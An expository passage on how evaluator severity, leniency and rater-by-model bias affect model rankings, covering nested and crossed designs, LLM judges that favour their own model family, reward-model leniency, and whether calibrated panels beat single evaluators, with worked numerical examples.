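The offset has dropped out. In a nested design, different raters score different models. If rater r scores K and rater s scores L, the expected difference is

(q_K − q_L) + (b_r − b_s) + (c_rK − c_sL)

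and the difference between the two raters' offsets remains.

Suppose model K's true average is 7.4 and model L's is 7.1. A rater who is half a point too strict gives them 6.9 and 6.6, so K still leads by 0.3. If the strict rater scores only K and an accurate rater scores only L, the averages are 6.9 and 7.1, and L leads by 0.2. If both raters score both models but the strict rater scores a larger share of one model's outputs, the error is smaller but of the same kind. The same kind of error occurs in a learned reward.

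In a crossed design, a linear correction to a single evaluator's scores can't change which model comes first. If every score x becomes αx + β, with α positive, the correction multiplies the gap between any two models' averages by α, so their order stays the same. Mean offsets, linear equating and z-scores all have this form when the analyst applies them to all of an evaluator's scores together, so they don't help if the only question is which model is best.

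A nonlinear correction can change how models rank because it can reverse the order of their average scores. Correcting each criterion differently can also change the ranking. Suppose model K scores 8 for accuracy and 5 for clarity, while model L scores 6 for both, so K leads by an average of 6.5 to 6. If the analyst decides that the evaluator compressed the clarity scores, and triples the gaps between them to compensate, K's one-point deficit on clarity becomes three points and L takes the lead.

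An evaluator can treat all models alike and still rank them incorrectly. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) shows that such a judge's scores identify the models' ranking when there are two score levels, but not necessarily when there are three or more. If answers are scored only as good or bad, a model's recorded pass rate rises with its true pass rate, provided that the judge passes good answers more often than bad ones. Suppose instead that the levels are 0, 1 and 2, and the judge's only mistake is to give a 2 to half the answers that deserve a 1. A model whose answers all deserve a 1 then gets an average of 1.5. The judge ranks it above a model with 40% zeros and 60% twos, whose recorded average is 1.2, even though the true averages are 1 and 1.2.

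### A fixed bar for release

Some decisions depend on the level of the scores as well as their order. Suppose a developer will release a model only if it averages at least 7. K and L have reference averages of 7.4 and 7.1, so both qualify. A rater who is half a point too strict would give them averages of 6.9 and 6.6, and neither would qualify. A rater who is 0.2 points too strict would pass only K, and one who is half a point too lenient would also pass a third model with a reference average of 6.6.

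Correcting the offset therefore can't change which model ranks first, but it can affect whether the developer releases any model. The correction has to be precise when a model is close to the bar. An error of more than 0.1 points in the estimated severity could wrongly reject L, while it would take an error of more than 0.4 to reject K.

A developer can compare a new model with the current one instead of using a fixed threshold. If the same evaluator scores both, the offset cancels. It does not cancel if the developer compares the new model's scores with stored scores from an earlier version of an LLM judge, because the two versions can differ in severity, as Sunkavalli found.

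### When each rater scores only one item

Nested designs are common when each user sees only one version of a product. Developers usually assign the versions at random to prevent systematic differences in rater strictness, but chance can still give one version more lenient raters. Wang and Shah proved that little can be guaranteed in this case without some knowledge of the raters' scales.

In the simplest problem Wang and Shah studied, two raters each score one of two items, assigned at random. They showed that no fixed rule for choosing an item from the two scores can guarantee better results than guessing. If the strict and lenient raters from the running example score answers A and B, whichever answer goes to the lenient rater gets the higher score, so choosing the higher-scoring answer is right half the time.

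More raters do not necessarily help. Suppose 100 raters each score one of two items with true values between 0 and 1, 50 raters for each item. If one rater adds 100 points and the others are accurate, whichever item that rater scores always has the higher average. Comparing medians would prevent this error, but Wang and Shah proved that medians also fail for some combinations of raters' scales.

Adding some randomness to the decision does guarantee an advantage. Their rule picks the higher-scoring item with a probability that grows with the gap d between the two scores, for instance

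(1 + d / (1 + d)) / 2

In the example with A and B, A leads by six points (10 to 4) if the lenient rater scored A, and B leads by two (8 to 6) if the lenient rater scored B. The rule picks A 93% of the time in the first case and 17% in the second, or about 55% overall. It does better than chance because the gap is larger when the lenient rater scores the better item.

The gain is small, and the rule sometimes rejects the better item even when both raters are accurate. If each rater scored both items, comparing either rater's two scores would always identify the better item under Wang and Shah's assumptions. The same comparison works for two models' answers to a single prompt, but a curved scale can still reverse the order of the models' average scores over many prompts.

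### Assigning raters to translations

One person can rarely score everything in a large human evaluation, so several raters share the work. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) studied how to divide it among professional translators. They collected nearly 140,000 ratings of short passages from 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese translation systems. The raters marked errors as major or minor, and a formula turned the marks into scores. Some raters were harsher than others, apparently because they disagreed about which errors were major.

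Three people had rated every translation, so the researchers could simulate many smaller studies by keeping only one rating for each. They compared three ways of assigning raters. With no restriction, a lenient rater might score most of one system's translations by chance. In a balanced assignment, each rater scored the same number of translations from every system, which cancels the rater's overall leniency or strictness. In the third, one rater scored every system's translation of the same document, which also cancels strictness that depends on the document, such as a rater's dislike of a certain style in legal texts.

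Riley and colleagues then measured how often a repeated study would agree with the direction of every significant difference in the first. For English–German, giving one rater all the translations of a document roughly doubled this rate compared with unrestricted assignment. Balancing the raters across systems also helped a great deal, but usually less. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), an earlier study of translation ratings, found that comparisons were more accurate when the same raters scored the corresponding sentences from each system.

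Standardising each rater's scores helped most when raters were assigned without restriction. For English–Chinese, it could make up for the lack of grouping. When one rater scored all the translations of a document, standardising usually added little, as one would expect if most of the offsets had already cancelled out.

Raters still disagree in a crossed comparison. Riley and colleagues compared the system rankings produced by pairs of raters who had scored the same documents. The average Kendall correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.69 for English–German and 0.85 for English–Chinese. If there were no ties, two English–German raters would order roughly 16 of the 105 pairs of systems differently. Neither offsets nor stretches can explain this, because each rater scored all the systems. The causes must be noise, curved scales or different views of particular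 systems.

For a fixed number of ratings, having one person rate each translation worked better than having two people rate half as many. Dividing the work equally between raters gave more stable rankings for English–German, but giving most of it to a few raters did better for English–Chinese. A stable ranking can still be wrong, since a single rater who consistently favours one system will produce the same mistake every time. Riley and colleagues acknowledge that reducing variation could move a ranking away from the true one.

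### Nineteen sources of news summaries

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish report a case in which correcting for differences between raters appeared to change which model was best. They analysed 6,312 ratings that 15 raters gave to summaries from 19 sources. Seventeen sources were language models in various settings, and the other two were human-written summaries and the first three sentences of each article.

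T5, an 11-billion-parameter model trained on example news summaries, had the highest raw average score of the language models. A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on similar examples came second, and a model of the same size trained on human feedback came third. When Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish estimated quality with the many-facet Rasch model instead, two models trained on human feedback, with 6.7 billion and 1.3 billion parameters, ranked above all the other models and the human-written summaries. They concluded that some models had looked strong only because their raters were lenient, and that others had scored lower because their raters were harsh or avoided the ends of the scale.

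This explanation fits poorly with how the ratings were collected. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of every article they worked on, which is close to a crossed design. A strict rater would have lowered all 19 averages by about the same amount, so strictness alone should have had little effect on the order of the raw averages.

The new order may instead come from the analysis. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted the Rasch model separately to each source's ratings. Each fit has its own zero point, so quality estimates from different sources are not directly comparable. A joint model with the source as an additional facet would have put all 19 sources on one scale, but they could not estimate it from these data.

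Some of the reordering occurred even without correcting for raters. When the researchers fitted a simpler statistical model with no rater term, the larger of the two human-feedback models moved up to second place, just behind T5. A change of scale is one possible reason. Many summaries received the top score of 7, and statistical models of this kind enlarge differences near the ends of the scale compared with those in the middle. The simpler model also used rounded averages when several people had rated the same summary, which could have changed some close results.

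The severity estimates for individual raters varied from source to source. This could mean that raters were harsher towards some models, but separate zero points and small samples would produce the same pattern. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call their results a proof of concept. A simpler test would compare two sources using only scores that the same rater gave to their summaries of the same article. The rater's offset would then cancel without a statistical model.

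### Choosing a translation system from skewed feedback

A developer can also choose between models while people are using them. *Machine Translation System Selection from Bandit Feedback* (Naradowsky, Zhang and Duh, 2020) simulated this with eight German–English translation systems, some of which specialised in TED talks or patents. For each sentence, an algorithm picked one system, received a rating of its translation and used it to improve later choices. The ratings were sentence-level BLEU scores, either rescaled or skewed to imitate a harsher user. The table gives the BLEU score of each algorithm's selected translations on text covering a mixture of subjects.

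| Selection algorithm | Rescaled scores | Skewed scores |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy (usually picks the best average so far, sometimes picks at random) | 35.0 | 33.1 |
| UCB (adds a bonus for systems it has seldom tried) | 50.1 | 51.0 |
| LinUCB (adds a similar bonus and also uses features of the sentence) | 48.9 | 45.2 |

The skew lowered LinUCB's score by 3.7 points and raised UCB's by 0.9. UCB did better with skewed feedback than with any other kind, although Naradowsky and colleagues describe skew as the most harmful distortion they tried. Small differences may be due to chance. For example, adding random variation to the ratings raised epsilon-greedy's score from 35.0 to 37.5, and there is no obvious reason why noise should help.

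The simulated user may also not have been harsh. Naradowsky and colleagues describe a "harsher critic" with a skew of 0.25 and cite the translation experiments by Nguyen and colleagues. The formula in those experiments raises each score to the power of the skew, so a skew below 1 makes a rater generous. A skew of 0.25 would turn a score of 0.3 into 0.74. Either Naradowsky and colleagues used another formula or their harsh user was lenient, so the results can't show whether harshness or leniency affects selection.

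A single simulated user rated all eight systems, so adding a constant to every rating would not have changed the order of their long-run averages. Curving the ratings changes the gaps between the averages but not the size of the bonus that UCB and LinUCB add for seldom-tried systems. This alters how long those algorithms keep experimenting, which could affect the translations users receive during that time.

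### Judges that favour particular models

Even a fully crossed design leaves c_rK − c_rL, the difference in the evaluator's leniency towards the two models, in the comparison. If an evaluator scores K accurately but gives L half a point too much, L can beat K by 7.6 to 7.4 when its accurate average is 7.1. Scoring more answers only makes the wrong result look more certain. An analyst can't detect the problem from this evaluator's scores alone, because they reflect only the sum of a model's quality and the evaluator's leniency towards it. Separating the two requires other evaluators or trusted reference scores.

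An LLM judge might favour answers from its own family, meaning related models from the same developer. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues tested this with four families of open-weight models in *Who Judges Matters* (2026). For each of 194 prompts, one judge from each family compared the answers from every pair of families in both orders, giving 9,312 judgments. No judge assessed its own answers.

The most obvious measure of favouritism, how much more often a judge prefers its own family than the other families, mostly reflected the quality of the answers. Across the four families, its correlation with estimated ability was .95. By this measure, the Qwen judge appeared to favour Qwen by 16 percentage points and the Yi judge appeared neutral, but Qwen's answers were the strongest overall and Yi's the weakest. Awuni and colleagues therefore compared different judges' preferences for the same family.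 The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each family won, counting ties as half a win.

| Family being judged | Judge from the same family | Average of the other three judges | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2 | 50.9 | 3.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0 | 54.4 | 7.6 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3 | 45.9 | 8.4 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7 | 42.1 | 7.6 |

(The Llama difference is 3.4 before rounding.)

All four judges favoured their own family, by an average of 6.7 points. The median gap between neighbouring models in the top ten of the AlpacaEval 2.0 leaderboard was 1.09 points, although the two figures measure different things. The effect remained when the researchers controlled for verdicts on which two human annotators had agreed. It was closely associated with familiarity, as the judges could predict text from their own family more easily, and controlling for this reduced the estimated effect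 by 61%. This does not show that familiarity caused the preference, since some other feature of the text could have made it both easier to predict and more likely to be preferred.

Other results are mixed. *Play Favorites* (2025) controlled for answer quality and found that GPT and Claude judges favoured their own families, but Llama and Mistral judges did not. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) identified a flaw in common tests of whether judges favour their own answers, and estimated that correcting it could reduce measurement error by 89.6%. Judges can also favour models outside their own family. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that judges favoured "student" models trained on data generated by a model related to the judge.

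Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, compared five newer judges with people's votes on 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two anonymous models' answers. The comparisons involved nine systems from 2025, and each judge assessed all of them in both orders. The table shows how much more each judge favoured a provider's systems than the voters did, in percentage points, and the Kendall correlation between the judge's ranking of the nine systems and the voters'.

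| Judge | Anthropic's systems | Google's systems | OpenAI's systems | Correlation with voters' ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +10.1 | +8.1 | −1.9 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +7.2 | +9.1 | +0.2 | 0.67 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −10.4 | +12.6 | +9.9 | 0.89 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +24.5 | −11.4 | −7.4 | 0.17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −11.0 | +15.5 | +12.5 | 0.89 |

Opus, Sonnet and Flash-Lite favoured their own provider's systems, but Haiku did the opposite, and Luna strongly favoured Anthropic's systems over those of its own provider, OpenAI. A developer whose only precaution was to avoid judges from a candidate's family would therefore miss some of the largest preferences. These preferences also changed rankings. The voters placed Claude Opus 4 seventh of nine, while the Opus and Sonnet judges placed it fourth.

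Haiku and Flash-Lite differed from the voters by more than 10 points in places, yet their rankings of the systems were the closest to the voters'. The voters put four systems from Google and OpenAI at the top and three from Anthropic at the bottom. The two judges favoured the same systems, so they mostly widened the existing gaps. An interaction that widens existing gaps harms a ranking much less than one that favours the weaker models.

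In 23 pairs of systems, one system had won at least 60% of the human votes. With 25 verdicts per pair, Haiku and Flash-Lite reliably picked the voters' favourite in 22 of them. Even with up to 100 verdicts per pair, Sonnet failed to do so in six pairs, Opus in eight and Luna in 16. Han and Kim caution that votes reflect what users like, which may differ from what is correct. They also ran Luna with its reasoning turned off, which may have contributed to its poor agreement with the voters.

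### Reward models that overrate particular models

Reward models can also be lenient towards particular models. In *CHARM*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2025) used five reward models to score various language models' answers to 805 questions. They compared each model's average score with its Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, which predicts how often users will prefer one model to another. The reward scores generally rose with the Elo ratings, but some models scored far higher than expected from their ratings. The clearest case was Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, a small model trained on preference data.

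To correct this, Zhu and colleagues estimated a separate offset for an overrated model by comparing it with a reference model, GPT-4o-mini. If the two models' Elo ratings are E₁ and E₂, the first should win a share of comparisons equal to

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁) / 400))

The Bradley-Terry formula converts the differences between the reward model's scores for the two models into a predicted win rate. The researchers added a negative constant to all the overrated model's scores and adjusted it until the average predicted win rate matched P. This constant can change which model ranks first because it applies to only one of them, unlike an offset for the whole evaluator.

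The original error is the difference between the reward model's win rate and P, divided by the larger of P and 1 − P. For Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, it was between 0.51 and 0.64 with four of the reward models and 0.16 with the fifth. If two models should win equally often, an error of 0.64 means the reward model gives one of them 82% of the wins. Skywork was the most biased of the five reward models, but its error was only 0.03 to 0.09 for three Llama and Qwen models, so it was not equally lenient towards every competitor.

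Zhu and colleagues then trained the reward models further on pairs labelled with the corrected scores. Average accuracy on RM-Bench, a test of whether a reward model prefers the better of two answers, rose by 0.74 points. Skywork's accuracy on chat questions rose from 68.7% to 73.9%, but the least biased reward model became slightly worse overall. The researchers left the effect on policy training to future work. If a policy can imitate an overrated model's style, subtracting a group average might not remove the leniency, because the leniency raises the scores of only some answers to a prompt.

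Another method corrects an LLM judge after it has compared two answers. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) uses human preferences to find groups of comparisons in which the judge is too confident in one answer, including those where only one answer comes from the judge's own model family. It reduced the measured family bias by a median of about 46% across the four datasets that identified the models, and raised the judge's accuracy by an average of 4.6 percentage points across all five datasets. These corrections depend on human judgments. A newly finished model has no Arena rating, so a developer who suspects that an evaluator favours it would usually have to collect some human comparisons first.

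## When a calibrated panel picks a different model

A developer who replaces a single evaluator with a calibrated panel makes two changes. Calibration puts the raters' scores on a common scale, and the extra raters average out some of each other's errors. If every rater scores every model, constant offsets cancel, so when the panel picks a different model, the extra raters are usually the reason. They improve the choice less if they make the same mistakes.

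### What calibration changes

Suppose models K and L have true averages of 7.4 and 7.1, and the strict and lenient raters from the running example both score every answer. The strict rater subtracts two points and the lenient rater adds two, so the panel's averages are correct even without calibration. But if a third of the strict rater's scores for L are missing, L's average rises to 7.5 and L ranks above K. Correcting for each rater's severity before averaging removes this error.

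Calibration can also matter when no scores are missing, because a rater who stretches the scale has more influence on the average. Stretching never changes which model that rater prefers, but it can change the panel's choice. Suppose two raters each score K 0.2 points above L, and a third scores L 0.3 points above K. K then leads the panel average by about 0.03 points. If the third rater doubles all score differences, L's lead with that rater becomes 0.6, and L leads the panel average by about 0.07.

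*GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) calibrated five LLM judges, which differed in leniency by up to 8.2 percentage points, on a benchmark of 820 problems. It fitted a relative of the Rasch model, with one offset per judge, to the scores of 53 configurations, mostly combinations of a model and a reasoning setting. After calibration, any single judge reproduced the panel's ability estimates with an average error of about 0.13 logits, and no configuration moved by more than three places in the ranking.

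The offsets matter here when a developer scores a new model with one judge and compares it with models that the whole panel has scored. When one judge has scored every model, changes in rank must come from noise or from how that judge treats particular models. Patel and colleagues advise against reading much into gaps of less than about 0.1 logits, so a single judge's typical error is large enough to reverse the order of models with similar scores.

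### The chance of picking the better model

Suppose again that K is 0.3 points better than L. Every rater scores so many answers from both models that random variation between answers is negligible. Only the rater-by-model interaction remains. Let each rater's error for each model follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5. The calculation includes no offset.

A rater's estimate of K's lead contains two such errors, so its standard deviation is 0.5 × √2, or about 0.71. The rater picks K if the estimated lead is positive, which has a probability of

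Φ(0.3 / 0.71) ≈ 66%

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For n raters whose errors have a correlation of ρ with one another, the standard deviation of the average lead is

0.71 × √((1 + (n − 1) × ρ) / n)

With five independent raters, the error in the difference between the two models' average scores has a standard deviation of 0.32, and the panel picks K 83% of the time. If the raters' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation rises to 0.55, and the panel picks K only 71% of the time. Even an unlimited number of such raters would pick K only 73% of the time, because averaging does not remove the error they share. A single evaluator whose error has a standard deviation of 0.39 instead of 0.5 would do as well as the five correlated raters.

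How often one member picks the same model as the panel depends on the correlation between the member's error and the panel's average error, which includes the member's own. This correlation equals the square root in the formula above, so it is 0.45 for the independent panel and 0.77 for the correlated one. The joint normal distribution then gives the following results.

| Five-member panel | Panel picks K | Member and panel pick the same model | Both wrongly pick L | Panel is right when they differ |
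|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 83% | 70% | 10% | 77% |
| Errors correlated at 0.5 | 71% | 80% | 22% | 61% |

Members of the less accurate panel agree with each other more often, so a developer who tests a single evaluator against a panel can't treat agreement as accuracy. If all five raters had the same strong preference for L, they would agree perfectly and all be wrong.

### How independent LLM judges are

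Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the dependence between nine judges from seven model families. The judges answered 1,000 questions from each of three datasets about what follows from a short text. A hundred people had labelled every question, and their majority answer counted as correct. Kohli converted the average correlation between the judges' errors into a number of independent votes:

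effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

On the main dataset, the correlation was 0.39, which makes nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. The equivalent was 2.4 and 2.5 votes on the other two datasets, and 1.7 for the five correlated raters in the example. The panel answered 72% of the main dataset correctly, while independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if they were independent.

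The panel beat its best member by 0.2 percentage points on one dataset and lost to it by 6.5 and 2.5 points on the other two. Giving more weight to accurate judges recovered little of the loss. But Kohli used the correct answers to identify the best member, and a developer without them would not know which judge to choose.

Adding many more judges hardly helps. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, ran 32 judges on the same three kinds of task and again found only about two effective votes. They also started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced up to two that made similar errors with individually weaker judges that made different ones. This raised the panels' accuracy by only 0.1 to 1.1 points.

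Yang, Hou and Yang reached a similar conclusion in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (July 2026). The main judges in their audit were four sizes of Qwen3 and four releases of MiniMax M2. The audit covered 419 adversarial comparisons from LLMBar, 894 comparisons from PandaLM, 1,997 from Chatbot Arena and 200 graded technical answers. Some juries consisted of one judge asked several times, and others combined different judges.

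On LLMBar, the errors in repeated votes had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax judges. A formula that treats the votes as independent mispredicted the accuracy of these juries by a median of 7.8 percentage points on LLMBar and 9.3 on PandaLM. A formula that includes the measured correlation was off by only 0.8 and 0.4 points. It predicts that if a judge is right 80% of the time and its repeated votes correlate at 0.7, a jury of five votes is right 81% of the time, compared with 94% if the votes were independent.

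The audit's own example is less convincing. The smallest Qwen3 judge was right on 46.3% of LLMBar comparisons with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. A judge that is wrong more than half the time should get worse with more independent votes, falling to about 43% with five, yet Yang and colleagues present this gain as disappointing. Their juries of different judges did fall short of the accuracy that independence predicts. Those juries are more relevant to model choice, because asking the same judge again cannot average out its preference for a particular model.

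Judges with different designs can still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three LLM judges with Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities and writes no explanation. When Jev was confidently wrong, 96% of the LLM judges' verdicts matched its answer, compared with about 50% expected if their errors were independent. On all seven datasets with graded ratings, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels.

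### Leniency that a whole panel shares

Averaging a panel's scores does not remove severity or leniency that all its members share. On six of Rao and Callison-Burch's seven graded datasets, Jev and all three LLM judges gave lower average scores than people did. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used a jury of three LLMs that was consistently stricter than panels of medical experts, and calibrated the jury on 300 of the experts' scores.

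A tendency to accept wrong answers harms model selection more than uniform strictness does, because it shrinks the differences between models. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (October 2025) measured this tendency, which they call agreeableness bias, in *Beyond Consensus*. Fourteen LLMs wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by school students, then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. People checked the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of it invalid. Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

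Suppose a share g of a model's feedback is valid, and a judge accepts a share t of valid feedback and rejects a share u of invalid feedback. The model's recorded pass rate is then

g × t + (1 − g) × (1 − u)

The best of the six models produced 95.4% valid feedback and the worst 86.5%. A judge with t = 97% and u = 20% would give them pass rates of 96.2% and 94.7%, so the true lead of 8.9 points would appear as 1.5. A developer would then need roughly 19 times as much feedback to detect the lead as reliably as with perfect verdicts.

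Majority voting can't correct an error that most of the judges make. If 14 judges each rejected 20% of invalid feedback independently, a majority vote would reject only about 1% of it. In the study, the majority rejected 19.2%, about as much as a typical single judge, because the judges tended to recognise the same mistakes. More than a quarter of the invalid feedback was accepted by all 14.

Jain and colleagues compared several ways of estimating each model's share of valid feedback. The worst single judge was wrong by 17.6 percentage points for one of the six models. The majority vote's largest error was 14.8 points, partly because 9.7% of the verdicts were missing or unreadable. After the researchers repaired many of these verdicts, the vote's largest error fell to 4.8 points.

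They then tried a minority veto, which rejects feedback if at least four of the 14 judges call it invalid. The veto rejected 30.9% of the invalid feedback and accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback, and its largest error was 2.8 points. Four votes worked best for the six models with human labels, so another task might need a different threshold.

Their regression method uses the formula above to estimate g for each model and t and u for each judge from all 196 pass rates (14 judges for each of 14 models). It anchors these estimates with human labels for some of the models. Without human labels, its largest error was 15.8 points. With labels for one model it matched the best veto, and with labels for five its error fell to 1.2 points.

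Jain and colleagues describe this last result as a twofold improvement over the veto, but the comparison favours the regression. With five labelled models, only one remains for testing, so the regression's 1.2 is an average of six separate errors, while the veto's 2.8 is the largest of six. The regression also assumes that each judge is equally agreeable towards every model, so it can't correct for a judge that favours particular models. An error of 2.8 points could matter here, since the best model led the second best by only 1.9.

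### Human and LLM panels on a Rasch scale

*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, from October 2026, tested whether a panel of people and a panel of LLMs agree once a statistical model has accounted for rater severity. Eight people and 17 open-weight LLMs, with 0.8 to 14 billion parameters, rated 1,600 news summaries from 1 to 5 on four dimensions. The researchers fitted the many-facet Rasch model separately to each group's ratings.

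The human and LLM panels' estimates of summary quality had a rank correlation of only .37. Restricting the panels to the three expert raters and the seven largest LLMs raised this to .69, so the choice of raters still made a large difference after the correction. The full LLM panel distinguished between summaries more reliably than the human panel (.95 compared with .86, where 1 is perfect). Its estimates were therefore precise, but they may not measure the same quality that people judged.

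The study also measured how far each group's ratings fell from the fitted model's predictions, a distance it calls residual hardness. A large value means that severity and average quality do not explain the ratings well. The human and LLM values for the same summary and dimension had a rank correlation of only .09. Compared with people, the LLMs had more trouble with consistency, which requires checking claims against the article, and less with coherence. Some of the mismatch may be noise, since each human value came from only eight ratings.

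These results are about individual summaries rather than the 16 systems that wrote them, so they do not show whether the two panels would choose different systems. They do show that correcting severity is not enough to make a panel of LLMs interchangeable with a panel of people. Agreement within a panel also does not show that its rating scale works. The LLMs in Sachdeva and Boudol's hate speech study agreed well on an item about violence, yet the thresholds estimated for that item were out of order.

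### Single evaluators compared with panels

Few studies report whether a single evaluator and a panel choose the same top model. Most report the accuracy of individual verdicts or a correlation across the whole ranking.

An influential early comparison, *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, April 2024), proposed replacing GPT-4, then the usual judge, with a panel of three smaller models. The table shows how well each judge agreed with people on three sets of questions (kappa) and how closely its ranking of models matched Chatbot Arena's (Kendall correlation).

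| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Arena ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | .627 | .841 | .830 | .667 |
| Command R | .734 | .902 | .815 | .676 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | .749 | .894 | .873 | .722 |
| GPT-3.5 | .726 | .859 | .833 | .730 |
| Panel of the three smaller models | .763 | .906 | .867 | .778 |

The panel cost a seventh to an eighth as much as GPT-4, and its ranking of models was closer to that of Arena's users. GPT-4 ranked another version of GPT-4 second, while users had ranked it fourth. Kohli says this study's results differ from the later ones because it compared the panel with the average judge, but the panel also beat every individual judge in three of the four columns.

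However, Haiku alone achieved most of the panel's improvement over GPT-4 on the question sets, and telling GPT-4 not to overthink raised its kappa on Natural Questions from .627 to .725.

Han and Kim combined their five judges into a larger panel by majority vote and ranked the nine systems again. The panel's ranking had a Kendall correlation of 0.78 with the voters' ranking, which was higher than the correlations for Opus, Sonnet and Luna but lower than those for Haiku and Flash-Lite.

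They also tested a cheaper precaution, accepting a conclusion only if judges from two providers both reach it. Among the 23 pairs with a clear human preference, Haiku and Flash-Lite were each wrong about only one. It was the same pair, so requiring them to agree didn't remove the error. Luna alone reached 14 conclusions and got seven right. Requiring Haiku to agree removed six of Luna's seven errors and kept all seven correct conclusions, but left 15 of the 23 pairs undecided.

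Two studies come closer to comparing top choices. *What Comes Next?* (2026) scored 32 configurations of story-generating systems with three sets of judges, each with one judge per kind of output. The three sets agreed on which configurations belonged in the top ten, but not on which was best. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged seven models including itself and put itself first. The researchers had two outside judges score the same models and took the result as evidence that the ranking was robust. But GPT-5.4's lead over the second model was 0.067, less than the estimated sampling noise of 0.08, so the choice between those two was uncertain even setting aside possible favouritism.

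Sometimes the choice of judge hardly matters. The four judges in *Magis-Bench* (2026), a test of legal tasks for magistrates, produced almost identical rankings, with an average pairwise Kendall correlation of .913. Any one of them would have given nearly the same broad ranking as the panel, although their agreement does not show that the ranking is correct.

A panel can even pick the wrong model where a single rater would pick the right one. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) proved that this can happen when raters' labels stand in for an unknown correct answer. For example, suppose two classifiers, X and Y, give opposite yes-or-no answers on 32 items. X is right on 18 of them, ten that 90% of raters label correctly and eight that only 40% do. Y is right on the other 14, which 70% of raters label correctly. X is the better classifier, and one rater's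 labels favor it, matching X on 16.4 items on average and Y on 15.6. But the majority label of three independent raters favors Y, matching X on 15.6 items on average and Y on 16.4. Voting makes the labels more accurate on the items that most raters get right, but less accurate on the eight that most get wrong.

### One good evaluator or several

A single evaluator is cheaper and easier to keep consistent than a panel. In GIM, one judge uses about 20 million tokens to score a configuration whose answers took 56 million tokens to produce. Five similar judges would use about 100 million. A developer with a limited budget may be able to have one evaluator, but not five, score every model's answers to every prompt. Splitting the work among five raters instead could bring back the offsets that a fully crossed design removes.

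The developer can also use the savings to choose and improve the evaluator. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) predicts the capabilities of new models and selects one judge for each task by testing candidate judges on models with known capabilities. Switching to another strong judge typically changed the squared prediction error by 0.30, while switching from comparisons to absolute scores changed it by 0.78, so the method of assessment mattered more than the choice of strong judge.

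The main argument for a panel is that developers often don't know which evaluator is good. In the audit by Yang and colleagues, a different judge came first on each of LLMBar, PandaLM and Chatbot Arena, so success on one kind of task did not guarantee success on another. A panel also limits the damage from one bad choice. Someone who picked one of Han and Kim's five judges at random would have had a one in five chance of getting Luna, whose ranking was much worse than the panel's.

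*Thumb on the scale* (2026) measured this protection. Replacing a lone LLM judge changed the outcome for 7.9% of submissions, while dropping one of four judges changed it for 3.8%. The paper acknowledges that dropping one of four judges is a smaller change than replacing the only one. A fairer test would replace one panel member with a new judge.

Panels that agree with clinicians about equally well may still choose different models. *DistressBench* (2026) compared all 455 possible three-model panels from a pool of 15 LLMs with clinicians' judgments. The best panel's kappa was only 0.0011 above that of its nearest rival. When one group of criteria was left out, that panel fell to 14th place but was still within 0.002 of the new leader, so many panels were about equally good by this measure. Awuni and colleagues found that changing the mix of model families on a panel altered 18.5% of pairwise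 outcomes, compared with a panel that balanced the families.
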